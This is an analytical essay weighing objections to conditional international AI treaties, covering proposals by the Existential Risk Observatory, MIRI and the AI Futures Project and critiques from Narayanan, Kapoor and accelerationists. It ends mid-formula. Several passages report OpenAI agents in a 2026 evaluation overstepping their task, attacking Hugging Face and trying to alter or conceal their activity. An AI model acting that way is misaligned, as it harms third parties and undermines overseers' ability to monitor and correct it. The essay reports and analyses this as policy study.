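# Objections that conditional international AI treaties are premature or counterproductive

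## What conditional AI treaties propose and why advocates want them agreed early

A conditional AI treaty is an agreement between states that restricts AI development only once a stated condition is met. This condition, called the trigger, might be a test result, a capability level or a finding by an official body. Companies can keep training new AI systems until the trigger is met, perhaps under inspection, and then signatories must stop some or all of that training within their borders. No such treaty is in force. Nonprofit groups have drafted several agreements of this general kind since 2023, and in the summer of 2026 employees and heads of the largest AI companies began to ask for something similar.

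The question here is whether such a treaty would be a mistake even if inspectors could reliably tell which states were complying with it. Whether they could is a separate dispute.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. Training one takes an enormous amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write in the form 1e24, meaning a 1 followed by 24 zeros. A compute threshold is the amount of training calculation above which rules apply to a model. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though some critics reject the concept.

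### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, made the proposal that gave the idea its name. In a short 2024 article, it suggested that a group of states, including at least the United States and China, promise to halt potentially unsafe training once AI comes too close to loss of control. The proposal extended the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other AI scientists had recommended in *Science* earlier that year. Such commitments take effect if tests find a dangerous capability in a frontier model.

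The following year, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* how such a treaty would work. It would cover any model whose training compute exceeds a threshold, whether a company or an army builds it. They leave the threshold to a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, and expect the institutes to revise it. In the international proposals they reviewed, thresholds for regulation range from 1e21 to 1e25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 1e25, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports from 1e26.

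Scholefield and colleagues call compute an imperfect but necessary measure of danger. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Governments can also count the chips, because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, but no one has a comparable way to measure the quality of an algorithm.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to let auditors in. The safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during its development, with some access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could audit the company's security and risk management. The institutes may also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk stays below a set level. They then judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use. If they conclude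 that it does, the states must make sure that its development pauses. Several rival proposals would let a joint international laboratory go on building above the limit, but Scholefield and colleagues grant no such exemption.

This treaty requires audits, security checks and reports from cloud companies on who buys large amounts of computing, all from the first day. Only the pause depends on a trigger, in this case an official finding about a particular model. The 2024 article proposed a narrower trigger, concerning only loss of control, and said the treaty would leave all existing AI unaffected. That is truer of the pause than of the audits that the 2025 version added.

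The article also suggested that developers could go on building general AI if they showed a regulator that their model's loss-of-control risk was below, say, 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000, which the Observatory described as the threshold society accepts for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper cites a different reactor standard, the American regulator's goal of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core, which is five times looser. Damage to one reactor core is also a much smaller event than the one the Observatory fears, so the comparison, if it shows anything, supports a stricter limit. The figure also applies to each model separately, so twenty models exactly at the limit would together carry a risk of about 0.04% a year, or one in 2,500, if their risks were independent. The 0.002% seems best read as an illustration of how a limit might look. No one can yet measure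 a model's risk with anything like that precision, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's own institute as saying that present tests cannot certify a system as safe.

### Where other proposals put the condition

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a draft treaty under which states would immediately prohibit AI systems above 1e24 FLOP and regulate those between 1e21 and 1e24 FLOP. Delegates would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, because better algorithms are expected to make dangerous systems cheaper to train. States would also rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run in progress. The cap could be lifted only if a new international agency obtained compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

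*AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, comes closer to a conditional treaty. Its six authors, who include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, present it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments strike a deal called Plan A, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country first publicly declares its computing infrastructure. All new training runs then stop for a time, probably under a regime that lets chips run existing models but not train new ones. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would force laboratories to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

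Plan A would take effect when AI development as a whole reaches a certain point. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* places the deal at the brink of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. Under the deal, software progress stops around 2030 while the world keeps building data centres. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and about another hundredfold by 2040. Like the Observatory's treaty, Plan A lets development continue until danger is near, but it has two governments decide together when that point has come, whereas the Observatory would have institutes examine one model at a time.

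The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, ask for less than any of these. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it within days. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists among them the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, along with chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. As Fortune (2026) reported, they write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they want the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They want the means to slow down but name no trigger for doing so, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not call for a stop or a pause. A government could grant the request in full without signing a treaty, though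 it is hard to see how a conditional treaty could work without such tools.

Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thinks the warning has in effect already come, because AI systems have started to help build their successors and because, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents went well beyond their assigned task during an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the steps he proposes. Outside evaluators would work permanently inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate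 with authoritarian ones. Amodei, whose company was preparing to sell shares to the public, adds the condition that no slowdown may let China overtake the United States and its allies. He does not want training to halt, and he thinks that even "an extra year or two" spent on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk.

### MIRI's draft, which does not wait

Many critics of AI treaties have in mind *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* rather than a conditional treaty. The draft's restrictions bind as soon as it enters into force, without waiting for a trigger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published it as an example of what governments could sign if they came to share MIRI's fears.

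Under the draft treaty, states would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than 1e23. The 1e24 limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so in practice developers would have to stop training new frontier models immediately. For runs between 1e22 and 1e24, a developer would have to notify a new international agency in advance, hand over all the training code and wait for approval, which would be automatic if the agency didn't respond within 30 days. Runs below 1e22 would be unrestricted. States would also have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. The draft also restricts some research and, as a last resort, permits parties to sabotage or destroy the AI hardware of a state that breaks the rules.

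This unconditional treaty contains a conditional rule. In the middle band, from 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP, the agency may monitor a training run and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. The Observatory's treaty works in much the same way but does not ban larger runs.

MIRI's writers say that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. Their revised proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. The full halt would be the final stage in a series and would continue until development can proceed without risking catastrophe. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not exist yet.

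Some objections to these drafts apply much less to a conditional treaty. For example, the complaint that a cap at 1e24 would end the training of useful models today is a strong objection to MIRI's text, but it has little force against an agreement that leaves training alone until an institute reports a danger, unless the critic can show that such an agreement tends to turn into an immediate cap.

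### The argument for agreeing early

Advocates start from irreversible harms. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have learned a great deal from accidents because people survived to write better rules. If loss of control over AI ended in human extinction, no one would be left to do that. MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it treats building even one as comparable in danger to a mass exchange of nuclear weapons. A smaller irreversible harm, which doesn't require superintelligence, is the theft of a model's trained parameters. Thieves could remove the model's safety filters, and no later agreement would recover the copy.

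Waiting for better evidence is riskier with AI than in most fields of policy, where a government that waits loses some time but gains a better rule. With AI, the government gains from waiting only if the evidence arrives early enough for it to act before the harm occurs.

Treaties also take years to negotiate and bring into force, as the dates in MIRI's notes to its draft show. A conference approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1956, and the agency was established in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which relies on the agency's inspectors, entered into force in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which cut their long-range nuclear arsenals, in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks, and it took effect in 1994. Advocates less often mention a quicker case in the same notes, the first limits on missile launchers, for which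 talks opened in 1969 and produced a signed treaty in 1972. These cases suggest that a treaty takes between three years and a decade or more. The NPT's negotiators could also assign inspections to an existing agency, whereas an AI treaty would have to create one.

Advocates, by contrast, expect AI to advance quickly. The Observatory reasoned in 2024 that one more breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might bring human-level AI within a few months of training. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. Amodei warns that within six to twelve months sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These forecasts come from people who already worry about AI, and they deserve the same caution as any forecast. But if even the slowest is roughly right,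 a negotiation that begins only when the danger sign appears could easily still be under way when the harm occurs.

The nuclear comparison has a weakness, though, because nobody had to persuade diplomats in 1956 that nuclear weapons worked. The weapons had destroyed two cities eleven years earlier. Scholefield and colleagues concede that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents well before any treaty exists. If they are right, the political will for a treaty may emerge at about the same time as the trigger, when advocates say it would be too late to start negotiating.

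Governments can act faster at home than through treaties. Fortune reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials found capabilities similar to those that had prompted the restrictions on Anthropic. These restrictions worked somewhat like a national trigger, though no one had written it down in advance. They affected the release of finished models, not their training, and did not bind companies outside American reach. Advocates stress this last limit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI developers that progress may soon require a slowdown and that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. A conditional treaty is meant to assure each party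 beforehand that its rivals must stop when it does.

Finally, advocates argue that a duty that applies only after a trigger demands little of governments until then. If the danger never comes, the pause never takes effect, so a government that thinks the danger imaginary should find the promise easy to make. This makes the bargain attractive, but the standing duties are a burden even without a trigger, and a false alarm could impose a needless pause. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, an outside assessment of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, partly supports the case. It finds empirical evidence of rapid progress towards AI that automates AI research, but much less understanding of how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. The institute still thinks some preparation is warranted. It also warns that "pacing" could mean many different policies and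 that a real slowdown would delay medicines and economic growth.

A little arithmetic brings out what the argument needs. Let *p* be the chance that a catastrophic danger arrives before states could negotiate a treaty from scratch, *q* the chance that a treaty agreed in advance would avert it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of having the treaty whether or not the danger comes. Agreeing early is worthwhile if

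*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

When *L* is human extinction, even small probabilities give a large expected benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in a hundred and *q* is one in ten. Their product is one in a thousand, which with eight billion people alive means eight million deaths averted on average. Advocates therefore don't have to show that catastrophe is likely, but they do have to give a basis for their estimates of *p* and *q* and show that *c* is small. The formula also assumes that a treaty can only help. If signing one made catastrophe more likely, *q* would in effect be negative, and a large *L* would count against the treaty.

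### Whether to wait for a trigger

Advocates disagree about whether a trigger would come in time. In a note to their draft, MIRI's writers acknowledge that governments might prefer to start with smaller steps that keep open the option of shutting down AI research later. They advise against this because they think the situation is already out of hand and are not confident that it will get much clearer before it is too late. Their colleagues are working on such steps anyway, in case governments want them. Article I of the draft likewise says that states should not permit work that materially advances towards superintelligence, because no one knows at what point further progress would produce it.

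The objection is awkward for the Observatory because MIRI shares its premises. If institutes cannot tell how near a model is to escaping control, a treaty that depends on their doing so may never take effect. MIRI therefore concludes that it is too late to wait. Some opponents of treaties have similar doubts about whether tests can identify the dangerous moment, but they conclude that it is too soon to write rules.

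Those who would let AI development continue for a while make two arguments against an early halt. In its summary, *AI 2040* rejects a complete and permanent pause because it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps in a worse political climate, and because the longer it lasted, the greater the chance that a secret project would build superintelligence anyway. On this view, a pause can last only so long, so it is better not to start it too early. The second argument is that AI systems somewhat stronger than today's, but still under human control, could help scientists learn how to make their successors safe, and an early halt gives up that help. Supporters of the halt answer that any AI able to do the hard parts of such research would already be too dangerous to trust.

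Events in 2026 offer some support to those who would wait. The attack on Hugging Face was a visible warning that came before any irreversible harm. It was public within days and helped change the mind of at least one chief executive. A conditional treaty needs warnings like this. But MIRI doubts that the most important warning will be clear or leave time to act, and one clear warning is little evidence that it will.

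### Two kinds of objection

Some critics call a treaty premature. They may think the evidence is too thin to support any particular value of *p*. Or they may accept that the danger is possible but think no one yet knows enough to write a trigger and a limit that would still make sense years later, which would make *q* small. Better evidence or tests could in principle resolve these objections.

The objection that a treaty would be counterproductive is different, because it concerns the treaty's own effects, and better evidence of danger would not remove it. A treaty might entrench the companies or states that already lead in AI when it takes effect. It might harm openness, meaning both shared research and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It might also start races or speed them up, if states hurried to get ahead before the limits applied. Some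 of these critics also object to a treaty's aim of nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain a powerful capability. They would rather invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source, and they count whatever a treaty takes away from that effort as part of *c*.

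## The view that AI is a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail for resilience over nonproliferation. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world but took decades to do so. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan denied being an AI sceptic. He said that existential threats were a valid worry and that he was glad people research them.

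In May 2026 the two published another essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Neither essay considers a conditional AI treaty. The 2025 essay's examples of nonproliferation were export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models. The 2026 essay discusses the NPT and the IAEA, but only to show how much effort it takes to contain a dangerous technology. Their view of a conditional treaty therefore has to be inferred, and some of their arguments apply to it much better than others.

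### Slow diffusion and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Methods can improve quickly, but dependable products take longer, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around production lines, some forty years after Edison's first central power station. More recently, a tool for predicting sepsis, whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, performed well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

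Those last figures are two years old, but Mint's column *Data-centre slowdown* describes a similar gap in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had just released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics, while the columnist's bank had no chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer. One customer's complaint is weak evidence of the overall rate of adoption, but it shows how far use can lag behind methods.

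Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. On this view, a treaty that counts FLOP and halts training intervenes at the wrong stage. They also expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment of takeoff, so there would be no obvious point at which to set a treaty's trigger.

Their second main claim is that people can keep control of advanced AI. In their account, people would lose control if AI became more capable, used its capabilities to gain power, and then acted against human interests. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the power it gets. Companies can audit and monitor their systems, install automatic cut-offs, and give each system access only to what its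 task requires. Businesses have a reason to do this, since badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes, and regulation can fill the gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them, they argue, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with an important decision.

Slow diffusion does not stop misuse, however. The 2026 essay acknowledges that an attacker can use a technology to cause harm before organisations adopt it. The normal-technology view's answer to misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared its defences.

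### The argument against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments face a dilemma, because containing a superintelligence would require central control over AI, whereas protecting people from terrorists, criminals and exploitative companies requires spreading power and access more widely. A policy designed for one danger may worsen the other. They think estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too poorly grounded to settle the matter, so they look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever view proves right. Most of what they call resilience passes this test, but they argue that nonproliferation does not.

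They first argue that the knowledge has already spread widely. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a government or a rich company can easily afford to train a leading model. In 2026 they added that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, while AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They also said that hostile states can match the best models within months.

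Treaty advocates dispute the point about bottlenecks, because training also needs advanced chips. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* is an interview with two of the more than two dozen researchers who proposed a pause of about ten years in October 2026. Under the proposal, manufacturers would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. The researchers think this could work because a few companies have near-monopolies over much of the chip supply chain, which would make chips a bottleneck for AI, at least for now.

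Narayanan and Kapoor point out that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep making a given capability easier to reach. If, for illustration, the compute required halved every year, a dangerous capability that took 1e25 FLOP when states signed a treaty would take just under 1e22 ten years later. MIRI's draft treaty would not restrict that training run, because it exempts runs below 1e22. States could keep lowering the limit, and some drafts provide for regular reviews, but each reduction would bring more computers and more people under inspection.

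This is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect enforcement to become harsher. Inspectors can watch a few enormous data centres much more easily than thousands of ordinary ones. In the later essay they ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or limit the movement of AI researchers between countries. If supporters can't name a limit, Narayanan and Kapoor expect demands for government power to grow as AI improves. A treaty can answer this challenge better than most policies, because its drafters have to write the limits down. But a treaty whose limits must keep tightening to remain useful would confirm much of what Narayanan and Kapoor fear. In the earlier formula, *q*, the chance that the treaty averts the danger, would fall over time while the treaty's cost *c* rose.

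Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a policy resting on one chokepoint fails badly if that chokepoint stops working, for example because someone leaks a model's parameters or a technical breakthrough makes training cheap. A country that had relied on keeping AI scarce would then have weak defences against the danger. They add that restrictions would concentrate the market, so that one flaw in a widely used model could expose every application built on it. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

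This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone, but a state can sign a treaty and improve its defences too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nonproliferation is also a mindset that draws attention away from those defences. That may be true, but they offer little support for it.

A conditional treaty also differs from nonproliferation, which stops most actors from obtaining a capability that a few already have. A pause would stop all signatories, including the leaders, from creating a new capability. The point about rivals catching up within months is therefore somewhat weaker, because signatories would produce no newer model to catch up with during a pause. States outside the treaty could still catch up and then move ahead.

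### The marks of an extraordinary intervention

The 2026 essay is a reply to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), in which the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. In response, they define extraordinary interventions as ones that tend to be precautionary, to burden people who are not responsible for the harm, and to bypass the normal process of government. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the justification it needs, though none of them rules a policy out. They place voluntary testing before release low on this scale and call American export controls on chips a modest intervention.

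A policy is precautionary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet occurred. MIRI's draft is clearly precautionary. A conditional treaty is less so, because its pause begins only after there is evidence about an actual model. But a worrying test result is still a prediction of harm, and the audits apply before any model has failed a test. States could make the treaty less precautionary by choosing a trigger such as a serious incident, but then the pause would begin only after the incident had happened. For Narayanan and Kapoor, it also matters whether a less restrictive policy, such as building resilience, would work as well.

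Whether a treaty burdens the wrong people depends on the danger it addresses. If a terrorist misuses a model, a pause punishes the developer and honest users for someone else's crime. If a model escapes control without any malicious user, its developer is the obvious party to restrain. This criticism therefore applies much more to a trigger based on misuse than to the Observatory's original trigger, which concerned only loss of control. It also applies more to Plan A than to the Observatory's treaty, because Plan A would halt even companies whose models had shown no problem.

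When Narayanan and Kapoor criticize bypassing the normal process, they mean emergency declarations and executive orders. A treaty that legislatures debate and ratify may escape this criticism. It could even be more democratic than having no treaty. In 2026, for example, American officials restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without a trigger written in advance. But governments sometimes conclude international agreements without a vote in the legislature, and such an agreement would lose this advantage. Even a ratified treaty would let an institute's finding start a pause without a new vote. Legislatures often delegate decisions to regulators, but they can usually take that power back more easily than they can amend a treaty.

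### Encryption and the 1995 bomb-information bill

Narayanan and Kapoor use two American precedents to show how restrictions on information can overreach. One is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime by sharing instructions.

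The federal government also tried to restrict encryption software, arguing that criminals would use it to hide their communications. It imposed export controls, proposed that all such software include a backdoor for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

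The encryption precedent applies to some AI controls and not others. A government has little hope of suppressing code that fits on a T-shirt, and the same may be true of published research or a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But training a new frontier model requires a data centre, which is easier to control. A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology raised a different objection, writing that encryption protects individuals against powerful institutions, while many AI technologies give those institutions more power.

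Two cases of overreach also don't show how often restrictions are mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention that the invention of dynamite, and the terrorism that followed, led Americans to accept more surveillance by the FBI. They also call nuclear nonproliferation at least somewhat enforceable, though it has required enormous diplomatic effort and spending, and even military confrontation.

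### Resilience in practice

Computer security is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of resilience. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, issued fixes faster, and paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been finding flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders have gained from these tools because they can examine their own systems more deeply than an attacker can. Narayanan and Kapoor now want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, along with rewards for people who find flaws in software outside the technology industry.

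They don't claim that the earlier transition went smoothly. For a time attackers had the advantage, and teenagers brought down some of the largest websites. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could give attackers the advantage again and that many of these poorly defended organisations will be at real risk.

They propose defending against biological attacks at the steps after an attacker gets instructions, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders better, governments could track dangerous materials, and trusted experts could try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find out where the defences fail. These measures would work just as well against an attacker who had never used AI.

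But governments have done little of this. The two blame the American federal government's structure, in which too many parties can block a decision and procedures have multiplied. Their alternative to extraordinary intervention therefore depends on a kind of competence they say the government often lacks. A treaty would also need competent officials, but fewer of them, which is partly why restricting a handful of AI companies looks tempting.

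### How far they stand from a conditional treaty

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is closer to support for a conditional treaty than the contrast between resilience and nonproliferation suggests. In 2025 they supported early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, transparency from developers and more international cooperation. They also wanted governments to be better prepared to change course if AI does not develop as the two expect. A conditional treaty is one way to prepare for that, and several of its standing duties resemble policies they supported. An agreement under which states shared incident reports and had to consult each other after a warning might well suit them.

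Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to the automatic pause. When a warning comes, they want society to strengthen its defences against that particular danger, and they doubt that any single capability level can mark when training in general becomes unsafe. In the meantime, they cautiously favour open models and wide access to AI, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. If states followed this advice for several years and the trigger was then met, a pause would be harder to enforce than if they had kept powerful models scarce.

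### Whether restrictions could buy time

Restrictions might provide the time needed to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, saying that testing before release could give defenders longer to prepare and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But they think open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely that this would gain at most a few months. The urgent task, on their view, is to use those months well.

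Hospitals that have to replace old software, and legislatures that have to fund the work, can do little in a few months. If AI helps attackers before these institutions are ready, a longer delay would be valuable. An international pause might provide one, while controls on American companies alone would not. But this argument supports only a temporary pause, and it works only if governments use the time to improve their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt that they would.

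### Whether resilience answers loss of control

A more serious reply is that resilience requires a society that survives to recover, and human extinction would leave none. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that strong cyber defences protect against a rogue AI as well as a human attacker, and that detecting deceptive AI is an engineering problem that developers can use AI to work on. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, one that may be zero. Their answer is reasonable if AI systems remain no more capable than people working with AI, but more defences would not help much against a system that could find ways around all of them.

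The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is largely about where AI improves. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares *AI as Normal Technology* with *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect progress to depend on lessons from real use. Waymo's self-driving cars needed two decades of development and careful road trials, while the program AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after about three hours of playing against itself. Society will see the dangers develop and can respond if AI research resembles driving, but if it resembles chess, slow adoption offers no protection and a rule that does not cover training may come too late.

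Critics have also questioned the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may explain its popularity but doesn't count against its argument. More usefully, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting chief executives to hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. People who routinely accepted an AI's advice on the largest questions might lose much of their real control, even if they formally kept it.

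The incidents of 2026 tested Kapoor and Narayanan's view, and they responded that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They agree with security specialists that OpenAI had not controlled its agents adequately and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they think controlling more capable agents will require new research and investment. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they describe standards for how AI companies organise themselves as a key way to "pace the frontier", though Amodei meant something much stronger by the phrase. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also favours less sweeping measures, though its writers claim no expertise in AI and reason mainly from environmental controversies.

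Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. These admissions weaken their earlier case for regulating use instead of development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so a rule that applied only when a product reached customers would not have covered them. The audits during development that Scholefield and colleagues propose might have caught them.

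Kapoor and Narayanan still believe that AI's dangers grow gradually enough for people to notice them. They point out that the agents' behaviour became public while they were far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of the agents tried to alter or conceal parts of their activity, so later agents may be harder to catch. But if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about gradual change, a conditional treaty becomes more workable, since it needs warnings that arrive before irreversible harm. They would use such warnings to improve control without stopping training, and are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI's capabilities if companies and governments invest enough in it. Treaty advocates want an agreed way to stop training if control can't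 keep pace.

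## The accelerationist case against slowing AI by treaty

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will transform the world quickly, but many accelerationists think it could. These accelerationists oppose a treaty because the more AI can do for people, the more people lose by waiting for it. Some also fear any institution powerful enough to enforce a worldwide delay.

### Who the accelerationists are

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a loose online movement whose members want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought similar views to a much larger audience in October 2023 with his essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In its central passage on AI, reproduced in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*, he writes that AI could prevent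 many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder". Taken literally, this is an objection to any treaty that slows AI, whatever condition triggers it.

Market liberals object mainly to regulators. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is the clearest example. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) calls global control of AI through a worldwide authority "both unwise and unlikely to work". He accepts that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses of AI, but would rely mostly on constant contact between governments and developers and on "soft law" (informal rules and norms).

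The economics writer James Pethokoukis is harder to classify. In *FP! Week In Review #43*, Pethokoukis (2026) favours continued AI progress and doubts that governments will create a global regime, partly because of political polarization and competition with China. Two weeks earlier, in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, he had likened Plan A, the deal in *AI 2040*, to the calls for a pause in early 2023, but his main complaint was about the scenario's economics. In the scenario, output grows by 50% in 2032 and then doubles each year on average until 2037, while employment falls to 12%. He thinks a public backlash would prevent this. Thierer shares his doubt that a treaty is realistic, but also thinks it would be dangerous. The camps still overlap, since Pethokoukis told Andreessen in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he loved the manifesto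 for confirming the main ideas of Pethokoukis's own book.

Other critics would reject a halt but accept some slowing. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball says that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", which most people would call acceleration. Ball also thinks that with even moderate prudence things will probably go extraordinarily well. The policy economist Samuel Hammond, whom Zvi also quotes, wants American AI companies to form a consortium with a narrow exemption from competition law, so that they can share safety practices and agree on delays. He would deal with China afterwards.

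Neither man endorses a treaty in these remarks. But both accept that AI could progress too fast and that someone should be able to slow it, which Andreessen denies in his essay. They would probably judge a conditional treaty by how long its pause lasted and who controlled it.

### What waiting costs

Thierer describes the hidden costs "of saying no" to a technology: products that never get made, higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs. Developers learn by trial and error, and he cites a history of technology that claims regulation cut this learning short in American nuclear power and aviation. He also thinks the best remedy for a technology's risks is often more technology, so blocking AI could leave people exposed to dangers it would have reduced.

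The philosopher Nick Bostrom is an unlikely ally for accelerationists, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of advanced AI. But he has since tried to quantify the harm of waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

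In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, if it goes well, gives them medicine that keeps their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If launching it would kill everyone with probability *x*, then launching gives people more expected years than never launching when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

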